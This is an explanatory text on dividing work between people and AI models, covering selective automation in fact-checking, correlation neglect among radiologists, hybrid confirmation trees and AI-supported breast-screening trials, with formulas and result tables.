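Someone who combined the prediction perfectly with their own evidence would be at least as accurate as the model on average, since they would overrule it only when the other answer had become more likely. V(x) would then be at least max(x, 1 − x) for every x. Automation could save that person time but couldn't improve accuracy. So if taking cases away from people who can see the prediction improves accuracy, it is because they make mistakes in using it.

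The method assumes that V does not depend on the disclosure policy, which is the rule for what people see about each case. Someone who sees "70%" must be equally accurate whether the model gave this statement exactly 70% or the figure is an average over statements at 50% and 90%. A phrase that conveys the same probability must also have the same effect as "70%". If the assumption holds, one experiment that shows people the exact probabilities is enough to predict their accuracy under untested policies. People can be biased or put in less effort, as long as both depend only on the probability they see.

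The assumption can fail when people and the model rely on the same evidence. Suppose a person has exactly the same information as the model. If a policy shows "50%" only beside statements to which the model gives 50%, this person is right half the time. A second policy might show "50%" beside an equal mix of statements to which the model correctly gives 100% and 0%. The person would see the same figure but get every statement right. V(0.5) would then be 0.5 under the first policy and 1 under the second.

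### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of which were true. GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time of the experiment in 2024, gave a probability that each statement was true without internet access. The researchers then calibrated these probabilities. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their estimates, and they saw the correct answer after every statement.

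In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the model's exact probability for each one. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the model's 73.3%, but people and the model did well on different statements. When the model gave 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. When it gave 81%, they were right 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by copying it. By these estimates, the model should decide statements to which it gives a probability below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest.

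The first-stage results can also be used to choose how much to tell people about the statements they decide. People were right 73% of the time when the displayed probability was 24%, and 79% of the time when it was 81%. With equal numbers of each, that averages 76%. If the screen instead showed the average probability, about 52%, for every statement, people would be right only about 63% of the time. V was convex over its whole range, so people were predicted to be at least as accurate with exact probabilities as with any vaguer signal.

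The second stage tested five policies on 2,000 other people. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each policy, in random order. The researchers had fixed the policies in advance in a public amendment to their plan, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
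|---|---|---|---|
| Model below 33% and above 69%, people in between | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Model below 40% and above 67%, people in between | 57%, the share of these statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | 65%, the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

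Most of the improvement came from selective automation. Even when people saw no predictions for their share of the statements, accuracy was almost six points higher than when people decided every statement without predictions. Showing them predictions for their share added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The model was unsure about all of these statements, so its predictions could help little. People's accuracy rose only from 62% at a displayed probability of 50% to 64% at 57%.

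Showing people the prediction did improve their accuracy by 3.4 points when they had to decide every case, because they then saw the model's confident predictions too. Showing it as one of three levels worked as well as showing an exact probability. An office could therefore label predictions "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", although the experiment showed the levels as percentages and did not test these labels.

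The policies also differed in how much time they took. People who decided every statement and saw the exact probabilities spent about 45 seconds on each. When the model decided some statements and people saw exact probabilities for the rest, the average over all statements fell to 20 seconds. When the model decided some and people saw no predictions for the rest, it fell to 16 seconds, partly because that policy gave people fewer statements. The fastest of the five policies was practically as accurate as the best.

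All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy, but two of the errors were larger than chance would easily explain. One was for people who decided every case and saw the exact probability each time. The first stage had used the same policy, so this error probably reflects differences between the two groups or sessions. The other was for people without predictions, who did better than expected, probably because statements on which the model is confident are also somewhat easier for people. This is evidence against the assumption about V, but the violation was small, since unaided people's estimates were only weakly correlated with the model's (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones).

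Treating human accuracy as fixed would have led to larger mistakes. Unaided people were right on 61% of the statements in the lowest of the three levels and 74% in the highest. Once they saw the level, their accuracy rose to 73% and 78%, close to the 73% and 79% the method predicted.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that a formula combining each person's stated probability with the model's could be right 75.3% of the time, barely more often than selective automation. Collecting people's judgments first and then combining them with the model's would therefore have added little here. This may not hold for experts, whose knowledge could be more useful on the cases where the model is unsure.

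### What changes with a stronger model

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of a better model by keeping the human results from the first stage and replacing GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. They used 5,000 of the statements and no new participants.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
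| People decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of statements left to people under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from the best division over the model alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

People would still judge roughly one in seven statements, but their decisions would hardly affect overall accuracy. Most of these statements lie near the 33% and 69% cut-offs, where people are only slightly more accurate than the model. If people judged every statement, they would lose part of the improvement by rejecting good predictions, and their accuracy would be 3.4 points below the model's.

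These figures assume that people respond to "90%" from GPT-5.6 Sol as participants responded to "90%" from GPT-4o. This could be wrong if people trust the newer model more, or if different kinds of statements are difficult for it. The researchers also checked 20 of the statements that the new model had supposedly misjudged and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that small sample is typical, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, and the 0.4-point estimate of what people add is very uncertain.

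### Overconfidence and reduced effort

The fact-checkers' overconfidence showed in their most certain answers. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined their own evidence with the model's displayed probability, and compared this with the best possible combination. The best combination would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only people's overconfidence, the excessive weight they gave their own evidence, would have raised it by 1.7 points. Correcting only the weight they gave the model would have raised it by 0.1 points. The estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and they can't show whether a training course could remove the overconfidence.

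Participants also made less effort when the model was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the screen showed 100% than when it showed 50%. This may be reasonable, because a confident prediction leaves less to find out, but the reduced effort made their own evidence slightly worse. The accuracy they could have reached from that evidence alone fell by 2.7 points for statements to which the model gave less than 25%, but by only 0.1 points over all statements.

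Reduced effort can matter more in other settings. In Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise one. In such a setting, showing an exact probability could be worse than showing a vaguer one.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Assisted people can also go wrong by treating a prediction as new evidence when it is based on information they already have. Suppose that a disease affects one person in 1,000, and that a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other has not yet assessed them, the probability that the patient has the disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient for independent reasons, the probability is 83%. But if the model's prediction rests on the same reading of the same test result as the doctor's,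 the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the model's agreement as independent confirmation will greatly overestimate the probability, a mistake researchers call correlation neglect.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions of an AI trained on about 224,000 chest images, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They treated the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

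The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. With its predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI confidently predicted that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who would otherwise have been uncertain, but reduced it among those who would have been confident, and usually right, that a finding was absent.

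Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the losses. A radiologist who makes only that mistake still adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough, which is better than not adjusting at all. Double counting can push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose that a finding is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the chance is 50%, and the AI gives 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, it seems to support the finding, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But if the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist should probably become less confident.

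Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it reported higher probabilities than those who did not, whereas perfect use of the evidence would have lowered them. The researchers compared several statistical models of how radiologists combined the evidence. In the model that fit best, radiologists underweighted the AI's prediction and also treated it as independent of their own reading, which double counted the evidence the two shared. According to this model, double counting would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments, and their accuracy in those assessments did fall when they saw the AI's prediction.

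The best division of work gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. For airspace opacity, the radiologist's share depended on how the researchers valued the radiologist's time against missed findings. If a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed finding is costly enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. The researchers calculated this division from the experiment but did not test it. The calculation also treats each finding separately. A real patient may have several, so a radiologist might need to look at the X-ray even if the AI could settle one of them.

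### When overlap makes assistance harmful

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out how much evidence a person and an AI must share before double counting makes the AI's advice harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging a set of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable both estimates are but treats them as independent.

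Reliability is measured by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors. Write t₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, t_H for the person's and t_A for the AI's. The average squared errors are

person alone: 1/(t₀ + t_H)

AI alone: 1/(t₀ + t_A)

person with the AI: 1/T + 2λt_A/T², where T = t₀ + t_H + t_A

The last term is the loss from overlap. If λ is below one half, more of the AI's clues are new than repeated, and seeing its advice always helps the person. If λ is above one half, the advice helps only when t_A is greater than (2λ − 1)(t₀ + t_H). A weak AI then does harm because it adds little and the person counts most of its clues twice.

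For example, let t₀ and t_H both be 1, and let two-thirds of the AI's clues be ones that the person already has. The average squared errors are then:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with the AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | person alone |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | person with the AI |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | AI alone |

These values of t₀ and t_H divide the possible levels of overlap into three regions. Below 50%, the person with the AI does best until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. Between 50% and 75%, advice from a weak AI does harm, advice from a moderately strong one helps, and a very strong one should decide alone. Above 75%, the person with the AI is never the best choice, so the office should use either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate.

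Amin and colleagues argue that overlap tends to stay about the same as models improve, as long as the models keep using the same kinds of sources. If so, an office could not rely on a better model to remove the double counting, but it could train a model to predict what people miss, or teach people which evidence the model has already used. The formulas apply to numerical estimates by people whose only mistake is double counting, and nobody has measured λ in a real office. The cut-offs of 50% and 75% therefore do not reliably apply to any particular task, although the harm from uncertain predictions in the radiology experiment fits the general account.

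### Where the two experiments disagree

The fact-checking and radiology experiments both found that people make too little use of a good model, but they give different reasons. Both studies describe how people weigh evidence in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If true and false are equally likely beforehand, the person's final estimate is

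final log-odds = b × (model's log-odds) + d × (log-odds from the person's own evidence)

When the model's prediction and a person's own evidence are independent, the weights on them, b and d respectively, should both be 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b = 0.8 and d = 1.6 for the fact-checkers, who therefore weighed the model's prediction almost correctly but gave too much weight to their own evidence. For the radiologists, the estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they weighed their own reading about correctly but gave the AI's prediction roughly a quarter of the correct weight.

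Both patterns can lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose the model gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, while the person's evidence suggests 30%. The right combined estimate is 63%, so the statement is probably true. The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' weights give 40%, so both groups would call it false.

The fact-checking paper suggests that professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments differ in much more than the participants' expertise. For instance, the fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, so they could see how well the model's probabilities worked. Self-knowledge may also matter for radiologists, since the radiology paper cites an analysis by Martin in which those who judged their own ability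 more accurately gained more from AI.

How an office can improve the decisions that people still make depends on the cause of their mistakes. Feedback on their own past errors could help overconfident fact-checkers, but would do little for radiologists who already judge their own reading correctly and give the AI's predictions too little weight. Those radiologists would gain more from seeing how often the AI was right when they disagreed with it, and from knowing which information its predictions already used. If an office can't correct these mistakes, both experiments support dividing the cases between people and the AI instead.

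### Reasons to keep a person deciding

Dividing cases this way is mainly meant to improve accuracy, but an office may have other reasons to keep a person in charge of every case. Agarwal and colleagues note that society may prefer people to make final decisions, and some laws limit decisions made by machines alone. Someone whose claim or application is rejected may want a person to have considered it and to be able to explain and answer for the decision.

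On this view, the main drawback of selective automation is the number of cases that no person considers. In the calculations, GPT-4o decided about 54% of statements alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 86%. But in the experiment, people who saw the model's prediction and decided every statement themselves made 26 more errors per 1,000 statements than the best division of the work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated difference is about 37 per 1,000. An office that values human decisions for their own sake has to judge whether they are worth the extra errors.

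Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In the illustrative case at x = 0.95, the model alone lets five false statements through. The person catches two of them but wrongly rejects 12 true ones. If letting a false statement through is more than six times as harmful as rejecting a true one, the person is the better choice, even though the person is right on 85 statements and the model on 95. The method can allow for this if the office measures the harm from people's errors at each probability, not just the number of errors. The radiology experiment divided cases by weighting a missed finding about twice as heavily as a false alarm, a ratio estimated from the radiologists' own decisions.

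If an office automates the cases on which the model is confident and nobody reviews them, it may not notice when predictions made with 95% confidence start being right only 85% of the time. Staff who see only doubtful cases also lose practice with ordinary ones, a loss of skill that Parasuraman and colleagues ask designers to consider. Sending people a random sample of the automated cases, without the model's answers, would help with both problems but add some work and a few errors.

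Having a person make every decision does not guarantee that someone considers each case carefully. The fact-checkers spent much less time on statements when the model was confident, and an official who approves a long series of confident predictions may add almost no judgment of their own. If independent human judgment is the priority, an office has reason to withhold the prediction on the cases that people decide, which reduced accuracy very little in the fact-checking experiment. An office can also keep people involved in every case and use the model only to determine how closely they look, as researchers have tried in mammography.

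## Calling in a second person when the first person and the model disagree

A recorded first judgment lets an office compare the fact-checker's answer with the model's and pass only the disputed claims to a colleague. *Confirmation trees* (2023) proposed a procedure of this kind, now called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second person judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and that judgment is final.

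Each final answer therefore comes from at least one person, unlike in selective automation, but someone has to read every case. The tree also makes the second opinion automatic. This could matter in practice, because the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues seemed less inclined to ask for one after recording their own diagnosis.

### The accuracy of the tree

Let p be the accuracy of each person and q the model's, and suppose that all their errors are unrelated. The tree is right if the first person and the model are both right, or if one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

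accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

For the fact-checker, p is 0.65 and q is 0.80. Out of 1,000 claims, the first person and the model agree on 520 right answers and 70 wrong ones. The other 410 claims go to a colleague, who gets 65% of them right, or about 267. The total is about 787 right answers, an accuracy of about 79%.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Human judgments per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
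| One person alone | 65% | 1,000 |
| One person with the model's advice | 72% | 1,000 |
| Two people, and a third if they disagree | 72% | 2,455 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 79% | 1,410 |
| Model alone | 80% | 0 |

The tree always gives the answer that a majority of the two people and the model would give, so it departs from the model only when both people would. Here, two people would jointly correct about 85 of the model's errors and jointly reject 98 of its right answers. The tree beats the model only if the first number is larger, which means that

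(p/(1 − p))² > q/(1 − q)

With p = 0.65, the square of the human odds is 3.4 and the model's odds are 4, so the condition fails. With p = 0.70, the square is 5.4, so the condition holds and the tree reaches 82.6% accuracy. People must be more accurate to improve on a better model. If the model is right 95% of the time, each person must be right more than 81% of the time.

### Tests on recorded decisions

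Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI-as-advisor on the ten datasets from which they got their reliance rates. The data contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers paired people who had judged it without advice and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the model's advice.

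The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Its lead ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and in four datasets the interval included zero. According to the main text, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-break, but the table of results by dataset gives 20% for expert endoscopists.

The tree did better because of what happened when the first person and the model disagreed:

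| Who was right | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers, but tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. Tie-breakers supported a right model twice as often as advised people did, but rejected a wrong one much less often. At these rates, the tree gains about 7.8 points on the first row and loses 4.3 on the second. It gains overall because the model was right in most disagreements.

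Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI-as-advisor to both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. Based on their averages, the tree seems mainly to correct the second problem. Tie-breakers sided with the model 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. If a person given advice relied on it at these rates, their discrimination (d′) would be about 0.48, only slightly above the 0.43 for people who actually had advice. But their response bias would move from 0.63 to −0.31, a moderate tendency to accept advice. This calculation is rough because it mixes very different datasets, but it implies that an office could get much of the same benefit from one person who was more willing to change an answer.

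### Where advice did better than the tree

The hotel-review experiment shows this. Four of the ten datasets also had conditions, 16 in all, that added explanations or other information to the advice. The tree was more accurate than workers given this advice in 11 conditions, about as accurate in two, and less accurate in three, all on hotel reviews. Workers there beat the tree by 6.0 points when they saw the prediction with "87% accurate", by 4.1 points when they saw it with a heatmap, and by 1.2 points when they saw it with similar reviews, though the last difference could be due to chance.

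Unaided workers did little better than chance, so they made poor tie-breakers, and almost half the reviews needed one. This procedure reached about 69% accuracy, less than single workers achieved with an accuracy statement, which requires no second worker.

The 11 wins are also weaker evidence than they look. In three of them, the screen showed highlighted words, a heatmap or similar reviews without any prediction, so the workers had no advice to follow. In four others, the probability that the tree's lead exceeded one percentage point was only 51% to 55%. The result for dermatologists is more convincing. Adding explanations to the prediction did not improve their accuracy, while the tree was about three points more accurate.

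### Who gains most

Five of the datasets recorded the same people's decisions with and without advice. Berger and colleagues divided these people into three equal groups by their unaided accuracy and calculated how much better or worse each group did in the tree than with advice, in percentage points:

| First person | Any tie-breaker | Low-skilled tie-breaker | Middling tie-breaker | Highly skilled tie-breaker |
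|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Highly skilled | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The least skilled people gained the most on average from having a second person settle their disagreements with the model. But if the second person was weak, everyone did worse than when they were given the model's prediction as advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest giving the second role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases.

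The benefit of a skilled tie-breaker is probably overstated. The researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used in the simulated trees, so some people counted as highly skilled because they were lucky on those cases. In one skin-cancer study, each dermatologist judged only 15 images. The pattern also varied between tasks. Low performers gained 11.5 points when predicting rearrest but nothing in the skin-cancer study, where the best dermatologists gained 8.4 points.

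### Shared errors

Tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the model was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if everyone's errors were unrelated, so the cases that mislead the model tend to mislead people too.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test and gives a way to calculate how much shared errors reduce accuracy. It measures shared errors by Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two parties agree only as often as expected by chance given their accuracies, and 1 when they always agree. The calculation assumes that the model and the second person each copy the first person's answer some of the time and otherwise decide independently.

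Suppose κ is 0.4 between the two fact-checkers and 0.2 between the first fact-checker and the model, with the accuracies unchanged. The tree's accuracy then falls from 79% to 72.5%. The accuracy of one person with advice, at the usual reliance rates, falls only from 72% to 71.3%, so the tree's lead shrinks from almost seven points to about one. Most of the tree's drop comes from the similarity between the two people. When the first person is wrong and the model is right, a second person who thinks like the first will often make the same mistake.

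The earlier paper compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting. The tree was more accurate on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majorities of 15 people. In five datasets, people's answers were more closely related to each other's than to the model's, which helps to explain why replacing one person with a model worked so well. But the model alone was more accurate than the tree on every dataset, so an office that is allowed to automate its decisions would need another reason to use the tree.

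One such reason is that the office can control which kind of error is more likely. Most models give a probability, and the office chooses the cut-off that turns it into a verdict. If the model labels every claim false, a claim passes as true only when both people think it is true. If the model labels no claim false, the office rejects a claim only when both people think it is false. Cut-offs between these extremes give intermediate results. An office that wants to avoid publishing false claims can therefore make the procedure stricter without retraining anyone.

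### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening in the UK already uses a procedure like the tree, with people in all three positions. Two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, and arbitrators settle disagreements. At some centres, arbitrators also review recalls on which both readers agree.

Disputed recalls are less likely to find cancer than other recalls, but they still find some. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. Second readers, who did not know the first opinion, recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, audited 5,635 arbitrations at one English service. The third reader sent 27% of these women for assessment, which found 128 cancers, 3.6% of the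 service's total. The audit covers only cancers found after an arbitration recall, so it doesn't show how many the third reader dismissed.

Screening evidence also supports keeping the first two judgments separate. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs that second readers who could see the first reader's decisions copied some of the recalls. Those cases then skipped arbitration, and more healthy women had further tests. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* used simulations with Australian data and found that automation bias, the tendency to lean towards a machine's output, made procedures with several readers less accurate but improved the results of single readers. A single reader benefits from copying a good model, but copying in a group removes the disagreements that would have brought in another person.

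Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) came closest to a live test of the tree in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's original decision with that of a Google model. Twenty-two qualified readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that required arbitration under each centre's rules. Unlike a tie-breaker in the tree, they saw the first reader's opinion and the areas that the model had marked.

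| | Two human readers | One human reader and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer not recalled, after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The cancers include those that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram, which is why both procedures seem to miss half of them. The procedure with the model was no less accurate, within the study's margin of five points. At the centre that, like the tree, arbitrated only disagreements, the share of women who went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%.

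More arbitration offsets part of the saving in labour. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Their counts imply a saving closer to a third. A companion study of five screening services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the same assumption and estimated a 32% saving.

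Arbitrators correctly overruled the model on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it would have recalled, but they also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had missed 80 of these cancers, which appeared later. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the model had flagged about a third of such late-appearing cancers, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares fell to about 8% with the model and 6% with two human readers, so most of the model's advantage was lost.

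Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, call for research on building experts' trust in the model and explaining its results better. More trust alone would also mean recalling more healthy women, who made up 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases. The model was also sometimes credited with finding a cancer when it had marked the wrong place, which happened in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location.

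Hiding the model's output from the arbitrators would probably not have helped them catch many of these cancers. Human readers had already missed most of them, and an arbitrator without a mark to examine would have had even less reason to notice them. A tie-breaker who doesn't see the model's output can confirm its answer only when people can reach that answer by themselves. If the model detects something that people usually overlook, the tie-breaker needs to know where to look.

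Knowing that an opinion comes from a machine can also change how people treat it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one, once the analysis allowed for whether the first reading was correct. Telling reviewers whether the first reader was a person or an AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But this may have as much to do with the errors as with people's attitudes, since many of the AI's errors were false alarms over harmless calcium deposits, which a radiologist can often recognise easily.

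### What a fair trial would compare

The London study used real arbitrators, but nobody worked with the model as an adviser. In the ten-dataset comparison, people received the model's advice, but the tie-breakers were only simulated. Recorded answers cannot capture two possible changes in behaviour. Real tie-breakers would know that a case had reached them because of a disagreement, and might examine it more carefully or for longer. First readers might take less care if they knew that a colleague would settle the doubtful cases.

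The tree also used more labour in the comparison, between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, while the advisor procedure always used one. Some of the tree's lead may therefore come from adding a second person, whether or not the first one judges separately. The running example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the fact-checker sees the model's advice after a first judgment, and only the remaining disagreements go to an unaided colleague. With h = 0.34, f = 0.20 and unrelated errors, 289 claims out of 1,000 still need a colleague. Accuracy is 80.3%, higher than the tree's 79%, with 121 fewer second judgments. Shared errors could change this ranking, and the calculation assumes that the colleague is just as accurate on the remaining claims. But it shows that comparing the tree with an advisor procedure that has no second person can't establish the value of keeping the first person's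 judgment separate.

A fair trial would randomly assign new cases to the tree, to the model's advice alone, or to the model's advice followed by a tie-break from a second person, with the same staff and total working time. Another group of tie-breakers should see both earlier answers and the model's reasons, since the screening results don't show whether hiding this information helps. The trial should record each kind of error and any delay, because a busy colleague may delay a disputed case for days.

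Where the law allows automation, the trial should also include the model alone and selective automation as comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues' estimates for fact-checking suggest that collecting a human judgment on every case adds little accuracy once the model may decide some cases by itself. The tree would then be worth using only if its benefits justified having a person read all 1,000 claims.

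## Sending cases to closer review when the model raises a flag

Before anyone reads a case, an office can use a model's score to decide how much attention the case should get. The office picks a cut-off and sends cases that score above it to closer review. The rest get the ordinary procedure, which usually still includes a person. Disagreement, by contrast, can bring in a second person only after someone has read the case and given an answer.

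In breast screening, closer review can mean a second reader, a discussion among radiologists, or another test. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which a high AI score sent a mammogram to discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. The trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* invited women whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, and gave a randomly chosen group of them an extra MRI scan.

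### What a cut-off does

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have breast cancer. This prevalence of 1% is realistic. Among the studies reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography*, it ranged from 0.71% to 1.22% when researchers also counted cancers that appeared after a negative screen. The model flags 90% of the women with cancer, which is its sensitivity, and 5% of the women without it, which is its false-alarm rate:

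true flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false flags: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate a, the share of flags that are right is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)a]

If 10% of the women had cancer, two-thirds of the same model's flags would be right. Flags that are usually wrong can still help reviewers choose which cases to examine more closely. When 1% of the women have cancer, a woman with a flag has a 15% chance of having it, compared with about 1 in 940 for a woman without one.

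Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but sends more healthy women to review. The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread and with averages 2.93 standard deviations apart, which fits the example:

| False-alarm rate | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
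| 2% | 81 | 19 | 198 | 29% |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| 20% | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |

As the false-alarm rate rises, flagging each additional cancer takes more reviews. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% takes about 24 extra reviews per extra cancer flagged. Raising it from 5% to 10% takes about 100, and from 10% to 20% more than 300. An office that would accept 200 extra reviews to flag one more cancer should therefore choose the 10% row.

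A flag finds a cancer only if the reviewer agrees with it, and an ordinary reading can find a cancer that has no flag. If reviewers find a share c of the flagged cancers and ordinary readers find a share u of the others, the whole procedure finds

sc + (1 − s)u

With s and c both at 0.9 and u at 0.7, this procedure finds 88% of the cancers. Flags can change both c and u, because people may look harder at flagged cases and less hard at unflagged ones.

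### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme, tested a procedure of this kind (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The trial assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations receiving each score.

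| Score | Radiologists | What they saw besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one | nothing |
| 8 or 9 | one | marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | two | marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% of examinations | two | marks and an "extra-high risk" label |

The trial's instructions told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they had finished reading and turned them on. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

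*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
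|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the 45% implied by the rule, under which every woman gets one reading and a tenth get a second, or 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. The trial counted readings rather than hours, so the saving in time could differ if high-scoring cases take longer.

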